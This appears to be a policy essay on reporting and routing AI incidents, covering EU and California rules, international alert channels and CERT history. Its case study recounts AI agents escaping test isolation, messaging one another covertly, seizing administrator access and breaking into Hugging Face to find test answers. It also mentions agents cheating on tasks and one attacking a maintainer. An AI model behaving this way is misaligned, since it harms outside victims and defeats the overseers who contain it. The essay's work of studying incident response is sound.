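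*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the EU's AI Act but that future ones may not be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI supports the first claim, because it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days. The second claim is plausible too. One of OpenAI's two models was unreleased, and a law about products on the EU market might not cover an incident involving only unreleased models.

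Even where a duty to report existed, nobody could enforce it at the time of the July incident, because enforcement of the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Google's case is a better test of the duty. If Google learned of its break-ins when Irregular says it alerted the labs, and if they counted as serious, the code's deadline would have fallen around the start of August, some weeks before Google publicly confirmed them. Neither the Act nor the code makes individual reports public, so outsiders can't readily check whether Google or OpenAI filed one.

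These deadlines are too long to help contain an incident, whatever the threshold. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A report five days later can't stop an attack like that, but it can help other companies check their own systems for the same attack.

### The stress test of reporting criteria

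The laws' weak points were visible before the summer. Gomez and colleagues designed their eight criteria as a sequence of questions about whether an incident needs an international response:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing exclusion, such as one for military use, take it out of scope?
3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once.
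4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it take cooperation across borders?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Each incident ends up in one of three groups. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that others should receive information or support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The researchers walked ten documented incidents through the questions, with these results:

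| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-backed cyber-espionage using Claude; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian-funded influence campaign; pro-Kremlin websites built to contaminate AI training data |
| Alert | The exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
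| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting software; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework excluded the last case because AI had not caused the shooting, but earlier notice from a developer might have mattered a great deal.

Gomez and colleagues then compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53 and identified four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents. The most important is waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen its model or obtained help with a weapon, but the harm happens later and out of its sight, among people who don't know about the theft. The researchers argue for reporting before harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both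 the danger and its consequences.

A rule that assesses incidents one at a time can also miss the scale of a problem. Users of Grok, for example, produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak. EU financial regulation already requires banks to assess computer failures together when they share a root cause.

Thresholds can also be too vague or too high. Staff dealing with an emergency can't easily decide whether an AI system has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's numbers are clear, but so high that a cyber breach causing documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below them. EU financial rules again fall in between, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 in losses.

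The fourth pattern is treating continuing harms as single events. The researchers propose tracking the rate of these harms instead, which would require developers to agree on categories first. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for psychosis, while Anthropic counts conversations with "disempowerment potential", so their figures can't be added together.

The stress test is useful mainly as a careful reading of the rules. The people who designed the framework also chose the ten incidents and judged the results, with no independent standard for which ones deserved escalation. They applied their own criteria and did not systematically test whether the AI Act or SB 53 would have covered each incident. Two of the five escalations also seem weakly supported. The researchers say that the deepfakes and the psychological harm qualified on severity once they had grouped the individual cases, but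 also that neither reached level 4 in any single category on their numerical scale.

The paper describes the rules as they stood in April 2026. The strongest support for its first pattern came from that summer's break-ins, a test of the criteria that nobody had chosen in advance. A model that leaves its test environment and attacks a stranger would meet the third criterion immediately, on any ordinary reading of "loss of developer control". SB 53, which in most cases requires death or injury, apparently did not apply.

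Better rules for developers would still miss some incidents. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. The GPAI code partly addresses this problem by having signatories review police and media reports and tell outsiders how to report incidents to them directly.

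### Notice between countries

Governments have begun to agree to warn one another about AI incidents. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Little is public about which incidents either side must raise, how quickly, or whether the channel covers a company's accidents as well as a government's. A channel without agreed rules on what to report can still be useful in a crisis, when both sides want to talk, but it is less likely to bring early notice of an incident that embarrasses one side.

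Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising among other things to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Signatories account for five of the nine known break-ins of 2026, and companies that did not sign account for the rest.

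Public health has a much firmer rule. Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio from wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For any other event, notification is compulsory if at least two of these are true: its impact is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on the list of diseases that always require notification.

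The comparison is helpful, but AI incidents can be harder to classify than diseases. A laboratory can confirm smallpox, whereas engineers may disagree about whether a model that exceeded its permissions was out of control. A fixed list also can't include a danger nobody has encountered. COVID-19 was on no list when it appeared, and WHO first learned of it from a public notice by health officials in Wuhan, much as the world first learned of OpenAI's break-in from the victim. The four questions are a fallback for such cases, and the American state laws have no equivalent.

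### How early and how broadly to report

The best evidence for early, broad notice is that Anthropic discovered its own break-ins through a search it began only after OpenAI publicly disclosed its incident. OpenAI did so before anyone fully understood the incident, and California law apparently did not require the disclosure. A confidential report to a state office would have achieved much less unless the office had passed the warning on.

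Broad reporting also gives responders more cases to learn from, because it includes near misses. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. Under the GPAI code, near-miss data reaches the AI Office only as an attachment to a serious incident report.

The Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's case for narrow definitions and time to analyse incidents. Vague reporting triggers could flood regulators with trivial reports, and companies that must explain an incident within days may explain it wrongly. Anthropic's mistaken first diagnosis may be an example. Fear of liability also makes companies reluctant to report, even though the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

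The argument about haste is a better reason to delay the diagnosis than to delay the notice. A company can say within a day that its model entered someone else's network and take two months to explain why, and the GPAI code already treats the notice and the explanation separately. Facts about OpenAI's incident kept emerging anyway. Fortune reports that OpenAI staff disclosed at a security conference in August that the models had coordinated through message boards. Regular updates would have given such details to other developers' security teams without their having to attend the conference.

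The volume of reports is a more serious concern, but the numbers so far look manageable. If California's allegation is accurate, OpenAI lost control of its agents 80-odd times in testing. Even if several developers each reported that many incidents, the total would be in the hundreds, which a small team of engineers could sort. The number would grow quickly if the reporting trigger covered every agent that cheated on a task or exceeded a permission, since METR alone found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests.

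A short list of events that developers must report, whether or not harm has followed, would address most of both sides' concerns. Unauthorised entry into an outside system and theft of a model's weights are good candidates, because staff can recognise them quickly without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) names shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents as a research priority. "Loss of control" would need a tighter definition before it was added to the list, because otherwise developers would again decide for themselves which of their 80 cases to report.

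## Matching an incident to people who have handled its like

A timely report does little good if it waits in a queue for someone who understands it. In the earlier example of six companies served by three teams, sending each case to the right team raised a company's chance of getting experienced responders from 26% to 59%. A dispatcher who recognised the class of incident four times in five, and otherwise sent whichever team was free, would still raise the chance to 53%.

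### From symptoms to a responder

Emergency dispatchers and computer security teams route cases in broadly similar steps. A matching point for AI incidents, a shared desk that companies could call at any hour, could follow the same steps.

| Step | What it needs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Record the symptoms | Times, model version, affected systems, identifiers such as account names, preserved logs | Whoever notices the problem |
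| Compare with known classes | A searchable file of past incidents and near misses | Duty analyst at the matching point |
| Judge severity | Warning signs agreed in advance | Duty analyst, with the affected company |
| Choose a responder | A roster of what each team has handled and who is free | Duty analyst proposes, affected company accepts |
| Hand over | One written record and a named person who takes the case | The outgoing and incoming leads |
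| Reassign if the first guess was wrong | A set time for checking that guess | Incoming lead or duty analyst |

The person recording the symptoms should separate what they saw, such as "The agent contacted an outside server at 14:10", from what they think it means, such as "The agent believed it was in a simulation". Unlike the observation, the interpretation may turn out to be incomplete, as it did at Anthropic, and a dispatcher who relies on it may send network engineers to a problem with the model's behaviour.

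An analyst can then compare identifiers or behaviour. A shared account name or server address can show that two companies are dealing with the same incident, while similar behaviour suggests that separate incidents belong to one class. Gomez and colleagues set the time window for grouping incidents according to the type of root cause, which limits how far back an analyst has to look.

A dispatcher can route an incident with a single precedent and the name of someone who worked on it. With OpenAI's incident as its precedent, Anthropic identified three break-ins, the earliest from April, after about a day of searching. After Anthropic disclosed them, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler told organisations deploying AI agents that two labs' disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, which is a sensible standard for statistics but stricter than routing requires.

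The analyst has to judge severity before the cause is known, because establishing the cause may take weeks. The judgment has to be based on signs that staff can see: whether the activity is still going on, whether it has reached anyone else's systems, whether an agent has used credentials that nobody gave it, and whether other companies run the same model or software. The best-qualified responders may work for a competitor, or for the vendor whose product is at fault, so the roster should record conflicts of interest and the affected company should be able to refuse a responder.

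Sending a case to the wrong specialists adds little delay if somebody notices soon. In an invented example, specialists resolve a case in 10 hours, generalists take 30, and the dispatcher picks the right specialists 60% of the time. Trying specialists first is still faster on average unless the wrong team keeps a case for more than 50 hours before passing it to the right one. This suggests that a review at a fixed time, perhaps four hours in, may help more than a better first guess.

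Some decisions should be left to officials who answer to the public, not to analysts or responders. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to attack again if it stays online, but only such an official can settle whether to order its withdrawal when hospitals depend on it, because that means choosing whose losses to accept. These officials should also decide whether to warn the public before a fix exists and whether to tell a foreign government about a weakness in systems it also uses. Experts should tell these officials clearly what they have observed, how confident they are and where they disagree. Governments should name the officials in advance, because otherwise a responder working overnight will either make the decision alone or leave it unmade.

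### The handling of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its agents' hacking ability when the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, shared what they learned with one another, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's August technical report gives the fullest account of how people responded.

| Date (2026) | Event |
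|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent taking part in unauthorised messaging and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call responders to similar activity; they advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service; they take it offline and then rebuild it |
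| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to attacks on its own infrastructure |
| 20 July | The two companies link their inquiries |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its models' role |

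OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link largely by luck. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the break-in. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that OpenAI had also identified. Once people compared identifiers, they found several matches within a day.

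OpenAI is almost the only source for the decisions made in May and June. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at the company, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

### Which delays a shared matching point could have shortened

The longest delay was inside OpenAI. About 40 days after staff saw the agents messaging one another in late May, the leaders of the 5 July response still did not know about the messaging or why it mattered. The on-call responders of 27 June had also traced activity to it, so at least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the warning sign before the people who most needed to know about it.

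An outside desk could have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had called it, and staff who think a test can safely continue have little reason to call. If they had, an analyst might well have recognised the behaviour, since METR's catalogue, published that May, already included escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder. But a searchable case file within OpenAI, checked whenever a new alert came in, would have been cheaper than a shared desk and probably more reliable.

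IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes Jake Williams, one of the security advisory firm's experts, calling it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI failed to add monitoring after learning which service its agents were attacking. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident. But the company did have written procedures, including its response plan and a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* on detecting, triaging and reporting critical safety incidents.

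Outside experience might have mattered most in the decision to resume testing on 7 July. OpenAI had handled the 5 July event as a software security problem. It blocked the vulnerable routes, withdrew the credentials and told the software's vendor about the flaw. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. A responder who had watched agents work around one blocked path after another might have argued for keeping testing paused until someone understood why the agents were doing it. This is speculative, since few such people existed in early July and OpenAI might have overruled them.

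A shared desk could not have done much once the attack on Hugging Face had started. According to an expert quoted by IANS, the agents went from one compromised machine to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Only automatic monitoring or staff who were already watching could have stopped them in that time.

The four days from 16 to 20 July are the clearest case for a matching point. OpenAI and Hugging Face already had a channel, and OpenAI used it on 17 July to ask about its own data, but neither side knew what to compare. A matching point holding identifiers from OpenAI's 5 July incident and Hugging Face's investigation might have connected the two on the first day. This assumes that OpenAI would have filed a case it regarded as closed, and that Hugging Face had by then found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs.

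An earlier match would have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face. By the time the companies connected, Hugging Face had already stopped the attack and begun its forensic work, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first disclosure. But agents kept attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. A match on 16 or 17 July could have prevented that. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to file cases with a shared desk.

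Finding every copy of the model also took time. OpenAI's staff had reported by 23 July that all work using that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July the company shut down one more version that had been running with little traffic. An experienced team might have known to ask for a complete inventory on the first day.

### Safeguards that blocked the victim

Better matching might have helped Hugging Face investigate an attack. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

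There is little evidence that the blocked requests slowed the investigation. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost, and it says that AI analysis let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. The blocked requests clearly limited its choice of tools, but a victim without the hardware or staff to run a large model could have fared much worse.

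Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, says in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) that no leading AI provider offers legitimate responders a verified way around such blocks. OpenAI had a trusted-access programme for defenders, but admitted Hugging Face only after the two companies had linked their investigations. Hugging Face has not named the providers that blocked it, so it is unclear whether joining the programme earlier would have solved the problem.

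A matching point could vet responders beforehand and vouch for them to AI providers when a case opens. Vetting them during an incident would be slow and would encourage attackers to pose as victims. Hugging Face advises having a capable model tested and ready to run in-house. That remains sensible even with such a scheme, because an attack may cut a company off from outside services.

### Deciding when to raise the alarm

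In August, OpenAI was still developing a new escalation protocol, which deals mainly with the delay inside the company. It will tie severity levels to particular warning signs, including attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and evasion of another company's security controls. What the OpenAI team saw in late May would have met at least one of these criteria, as would the activity responders found on 27 June.

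The protocol will also set out who may isolate systems and coordinate notices to affected outsiders. The responders on 27 June identified much of what was happening but still advised that the test could continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert shifts the burden of proof to those who want to continue.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity, so agents could run for about an hour before anyone paused them. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, they could take roughly 300 recorded actions in that time. The company is working on ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

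OpenAI says its current system, which monitors models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning from this incident, so the claim is little evidence of how quickly the system would catch a new kind of behaviour.

OpenAI's published outline does not include comparing a new case with other companies' incidents. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert quoted by IANS, criticised the company for not calling for and funding a public working group on shared practices. The protocol should get the next warning to the right people at OpenAI, but they may again have never seen a similar case.

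Any such threshold produces two kinds of mistake, which trauma medicine has measured for decades. Under-triage means taking a severely injured patient to a hospital without a trauma centre, and over-triage means taking a patient with lesser injuries to a trauma centre unnecessarily. The American College of Surgeons has long advised keeping under-triage to about 5% and tolerating over-triage of roughly 25% to 35%, reasoning that a missed injury does more harm than an unnecessary trip.

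Ambulance crews find these targets hard to meet. *A Multisite Assessment of the American College of Surgeons Committee on Trauma Field Triage Decision Scheme* (Newgard et al., 2011) examined about 122,000 injured patients in the western United States. The triage criteria missed 14% of the seriously injured patients and flagged 31% of the others. Because only about 6% of all the patients were seriously injured, about 86% of those flagged were not seriously injured.

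The same arithmetic gives worse results for AI, because serious incidents are much rarer among alerts. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006. A monitor that caught all six and wrongly flagged one harmless run in a thousand would raise 147 alarms, of which 141 would be false. Pausing 141 test runs for an hour would be a modest disruption, but calling out scarce specialists 141 times would exhaust them and lead everyone to ignore later calls.

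This is a reason to set a low threshold for pausing and a higher one for calling in outside help. Many trauma centres similarly send a full team for the most serious signs and a smaller one for the rest. If OpenAI had used separate thresholds on 27 June, its responders could have paused the test without first deciding that they faced a major incident.

Sending seriously injured patients to trauma centres seems to save lives. *A National Evaluation of the Effect of Trauma-Center Care on Mortality* (MacKenzie, Rivara and colleagues, 2006) compared 18 American hospitals that had top-level trauma centres with 51 that had none. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 7.6% at the trauma centres and 9.5% at the other hospitals. Within a year of injury, the death rates were 10.4% and 13.8%, or about one life saved for every 29 patients treated at a trauma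 centre.

The benefit was mostly limited to patients with more severe injuries, which supports careful triage over sending everyone to specialists. As with the surgical studies, the comparison can't separate the effect of experience from a trauma centre's other advantages, such as surgeons on site at night, though this matters little for routing. Patients also weren't assigned at random, so unmeasured differences between the groups may remain.

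### How other fields choose the responder

Trauma triage works because ambulance crews can see or measure the signs they need, but poison centres handle callers who often don't know what is wrong. In the United States, a single telephone number connects the public and hospital staff to one of about 55 regional centres at any hour. Specially trained nurses and pharmacists answer most questions, and medical toxicologists are on call for the hard ones. The centres handle about two million human exposures a year, roughly two-thirds of them without sending the person to a medical facility.

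AI responders could copy several features of poison centres. The caller describes a substance or a symptom, and the centre works out what it means. Staff often call back to check whether the patient is following the expected course, so they can correct a wrong first guess. Every centre also sends its cases to a national database, where analysts look for clusters. But poison centre staff stay in practice because they take so many calls. A desk for severe AI incidents alone would be idle most of the time, so it would need to take near misses and routine questions too.

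Cyber insurers choose responders in advance. Many policies come with a hotline and a panel of approved law firms, forensic investigators and other specialists. A lawyer often takes the first call and hires the investigators, partly to keep their findings legally privileged. Having prices and contracts already in place helps the victim a great deal. The insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which firms do good work.

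The insurer also wants to keep fees down, and a customer who hires a firm outside the panel may have to pay that firm's fees. A panel built for ransomware may contain no one who has dealt with an AI agent acting against its operator. Insurers could fix this fairly cheaply by recording which types of AI incident each firm has handled. There is little public evidence on whether panel firms get better results than firms that victims find for themselves.

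AI researchers have proposed routing by subscription instead. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, relay a scheme in which a disclosure centre labels each report of an AI flaw and forwards it to everyone who subscribes to that label. Meta might subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports of flaws that affect cybersecurity. The scheme is cheap, reaches many recipients, and suits flaws that several models share.

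Subscriptions depend on somebody applying the right labels, which could have failed in the Hugging Face case. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, so its report would have carried no model label. OpenAI would have missed the report if it followed only those about its own models. Labelling the report by behaviour, such as "intrusion by an autonomous agent", would have brought it to OpenAI, but such a broad label would also bring in many cases unrelated to the company. Subscriptions also don't establish who must act. Ten organisations can receive the same warning and each assume that another is dealing with it. Subscriptions are therefore better suited to spreading warnings than to assigning a responder, which requires a named person to accept the case.

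### A hospital's or bank's first call

Deployers start with less information than developers. Suppose a hospital's triage software begins to put the wrong patients first. The vendor may have updated the model, an attacker may have altered the documents it consults, or a hospital technician may have changed the format of the incoming data. All three could look the same to ward staff. *SoK* warns that people in critical services sometimes use AI tools without approval or documentation, so staff may not even know that AI is involved.

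An incident can also have several causes. For example, a bank's AI agent might approve a fraudulent payment because an attacker hid instructions in an invoice, the model followed them, and the bank had given the agent authority to pay. The bank's security team, the model's developer and the people who set the agent's permissions would each see part of the problem. *SoK* describes a similar case in an electricity control room, and adds that it often remains unclear whether the vendor or the operator is responsible for updates, fallback arrangements and reporting.

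The first steps are much the same whatever the cause, so staff can take them before deciding who is to blame. They should stop the system from taking further actions, switch to manual work, and save the prompts, outputs, model version, source documents and record of permissions.

If the hospital keeps a set of old cases and the rankings the software gave them, technicians can then narrow the search by running those cases again. Different rankings suggest that the model, its settings or its source documents have changed, while the same rankings suggest a problem with the new data coming in. The technicians should run each case several times because AI models can give different answers to the same question.

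Sometimes the provider's monitoring suggests that the model caused the incident. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, describes a specific error that these businesses receive when OpenAI blocks a request because the model may be misbehaving. Its instructions are to stop further actions in that conversation, avoid automatic retries, and preserve the request numbers and records of tool use. This helps with agents that break rules, but the monitoring probably wouldn't detect software that quietly ranks patients wrongly.

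Each obvious first call has a drawback. The vendor knows the product best but has an interest in blaming the hospital's data. A cybersecurity agency will look first for an attacker, and an insurer may be working out whether the policy covers the loss. A deployer that suspects a live attack should still call its security responders at once. For other incidents, a single phone number, like a poison centre's, would let the deployer ask for help before diagnosing the problem.

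An analyst at a shared desk could also notice when several hospitals report the same kind of fault at once, which no single hospital can see. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same triage software, and each causes a fault of this kind by its own error once every two years on average. Three or more would report such a fault on the same day by chance about once a year, but four or more only about once in 15 years. Four reports in a day would therefore be strong evidence of a shared cause, most likely the vendor's latest update. The analyst could then send the case to the vendor's engineers and warn the other 196 hospitals.

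## Shared response teams and the record of the CERTs

Computer security has had shared response teams since 1988. A computer emergency response team (CERT), or computer security incident response team (CSIRT), handles or coordinates the response to security incidents for a defined group of organisations. Hundreds of these teams now exist, and they are the closest precedent for a shared AI response team. They have shown that strangers, and even rivals, can work together in an emergency, but it is much harder to establish how much damage they prevent.

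### From one worm to a network of teams

On 2 November 1988, a self-copying program, or worm, spread to thousands of computers on the internet and kept them too busy to do their normal work. Its author, a graduate student named Robert Morris, had meant it as a harmless experiment. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020) describes how computer scientists across the United States worked around the clock for two days to stop it, mostly by emailing and phoning people they already knew. Some wondered whether the fix they had received was really another virus, or whether the person on the phone was really at MIT.

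DARPA, the US defence research agency that sponsored the internet, responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It was meant to be a single, trusted point of contact, available at any hour. The Defense Department announced it on 6 December, and the first call came that night. By the end of the week its manager, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time, some with no computer security experience. Mark Zajicek, who had studied electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the phone, took down the details and passed them to colleagues with the right technical knowledge.

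An AI desk could probably open just as quickly, since taking calls and passing them on requires organisation more than expertise. But CERT/CC could pass its calls to engineers who worked nearby. People who have dealt with a misbehaving AI agent are scarcer, and most of them work for the labs.

In 1989 a second worm, WANK (Worms Against Nuclear Killers), infected computers around the world on a different network, DECnet. Scientists at different sites analysed it separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from seeing that they all had the same worm. Responders later concluded that they would have moved faster with a way to share information among people they trusted. OpenAI and Hugging Face had much the same problem for four days in July 2026, when each held half of the evidence.

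CERT/CC and ten other teams formed a "CERT System" in 1990 to coordinate better, and renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992. At first its members were mostly US government agencies. Because members could no longer know every applicant personally, FIRST required an existing member to nominate each new team and two-thirds of its steering committee to approve it. Applicants also had to say whom they served and how they could communicate securely.

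Several other countries set up teams after hackers used their networks to attack American ones. In 1992, hackers working through computers at three Australian universities attacked government sites in the United States and Europe. NASA subsidised Australia's network connection, so the universities stood to lose research money if the attacks went on. The Australian government refused to fund a response team, but the universities started one anyway in March 1993. The team became AusCERT, whose first-hand account describes how it consulted existing teams before opening (AusCERT, 2017). Japan and Korea modelled their own teams on CERT/CC in 1996.

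EuroCERT, an attempt to run a single coordinating team for Europe, failed. It ran from 1997 to 1999 as a pilot project funded by the European association of research networks. Some national teams wanted it only to pass on messages, while others expected it to work on incidents. Some also felt it was too top-down and competed with them. It closed as the money was running out and its main operator left for a job at Cisco.

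The European teams replaced it with a more modest service called Trusted Introducer. From September 2000, it listed legitimate teams and, for a fee, checked whether they followed good practice. By 2006 it had listed 92 teams and accredited 48 of them.

The European Union later made cooperation a legal duty. Its 2016 directive on network and information security required each member state to designate at least one CSIRT and joined these teams in a CSIRTs network. A 2022 directive, NIS2, kept this arrangement. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat. Members exchange information and can agree on a coordinated response when one of them asks, but each country keeps its own responders.

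This history counts against having one AI team for the whole world, even though a single team does best in the pooling calculations because it sees every case. Moira West-Brown and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, two leaders of the field, concluded in 1999 that no one organisation was likely to win the trust of every nation, and EuroCERT could not satisfy even the teams of one continent. Several national AI teams seem more likely, but without a shared case file they would lose most of the benefit of pooling.

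Incident records are hard to share, even in a standard format. European responders spent years developing one, IODEF, and contributors kept adding features. Don Stikvoort, who helped found the Dutch academic team, complained that "I could define my mother-in-law using IODEF". Teams could use it only after agreeing in detail on how to enter the data, and many of the Europeans eventually gave up on it. For AI incidents, a short form that labs all fill in the same way would be more useful than a complete one that each lab fills in differently.

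### What a team does with a call

Carnegie Mellon University's *Creating and Managing CSIRTs* (2004), a set of training notes for team managers, covers running the hotline, triage, coordinating the response and protecting the team's data. The team takes the call and compares it with other reports, as a matching point for AI incidents would. It then contacts the organisations that the attack came from or may reach next. If the attacker used a flaw in a product, the team asks the vendor for a fix and publishes a warning that doesn't identify the victim. The victim's own staff usually do the repairs.

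Early teams could spend time on each caller. CERT/CC counted six incidents in 1988, 2,340 in 1994 and 137,529 in 2003, or about 377 a day. It then stopped publishing the count, saying that automated attacks had become too common for it to mean much. No team could work through that many incidents by hand, so it made sense to concentrate on warnings and fixes that helped many victims at once.

The European teams' forum gave up operational response altogether. Its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT, kept an operational role, partly because members needed help translating one another's messages during an incident.

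Severe AI incidents are too rare to force a team to make this change. A team that received a dozen a year could send people to every case, and would often need to. An adviser can tell a lab over the phone to isolate a network and withdraw credentials, but finding every running copy of a model and working out from its logs what it was trying to do takes people who have access to the lab's systems and have read such logs before. Responders also don't yet have a stock of tested advice to give.

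CERT staff could also learn much of their job by following procedures. A 1998 CERT/CC handbook describes technical experience as desirable, but a willingness to follow procedures as far more important. That is good advice for hiring people to coordinate a response, but for AI incidents it would fit the staff who answer the phone better than the specialists who travel.

The low volume of cases doesn't remove EuroCERT's other obstacle, disagreement about its role. A lab may welcome warnings from a team but still refuse it access to unreleased models. In 1998 a working group of responders recommended that every team state publicly whom it serves, on what authority it acts and which incidents it handles. An AI team would have to add whether it gives advice or sends people, and what those people may see.

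### Evidence that the teams help

The best statistical evidence concerns one of the CERTs' narrower services, getting software vendors to fix flaws. When somebody reports a flaw to CERT/CC, it tells the vendor privately and normally publishes the details after a set period. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website, to study what made vendors release patches sooner. Disclosing a flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

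The two striking numbers measure the effect of disclosure, so they do not show how much CERT/CC's own involvement added. Arora and colleagues suggest that vendors responded faster to CERT/CC because it had better lines of communication with them and its analysis was useful. Both would be reasons to build an expert AI team. But vendors also knew that CERT/CC would publish, which may have hurried them, and setting a publication deadline takes much less expertise. CERT/CC may also have taken on flaws that vendors would have hurried to fix anyway. The study accounted for severity, but a severity rating does not capture everything that makes a vendor hurry.

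Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) reached the same conclusions in the journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, and found that they held in a second public dataset. This makes the pattern more believable but doesn't establish its cause.

A patch also does nothing until people install it, and a coordinating team can do little more than urge them to. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware locked computers in about 150 countries by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It disrupted about a third of the hospital and other health trusts in England, even though the health service's digital agency had warned them to install the patch.

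The policy institute Chatham House argues that the response to WannaCry showed the value of direct channels between technical experts, which can work outside the constraints of national politics. It does not measure how much time these channels saved or how much harm they prevented. ENISA described its work with national teams that week as the first case of cyber cooperation at EU level, but this does not show whether the cooperation helped. The most visible success came from one researcher at a private company, Marcus Hutchins, who registered an internet address he had found in WannaCry's code. He did not know when he registered it that the program checked for that address and stopped if it got an answer.

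There is better evidence that expert channels can survive political hostility. In the early 2000s, patriotic hackers in China and Korea often attacked Japanese networks over historical grievances. Slayton and Clarke report that Chinese, Japanese and Korean response teams nevertheless held a joint drill in 2004, a year before their governments formally agreed that the teams should cooperate. By 2006, 15 teams from 13 economies were taking part in the drills. This is mildly encouraging for the incident channel between the United States and China, although joining a drill is easier than admitting to an accident.

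Evaluations of national teams have mostly examined whether they do what they are supposed to do. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, which included the national response team US-CERT. It found that the centre had taken steps to carry out each of its 11 required functions but had not established metrics to show how well it was performing against the principles set in law. In Europe, teams seeking certification are assessed against a maturity model called SIM3, which covers things such as whether a team has a written mandate and an escalation procedure, but a team could score well on all of these and still respond too late.

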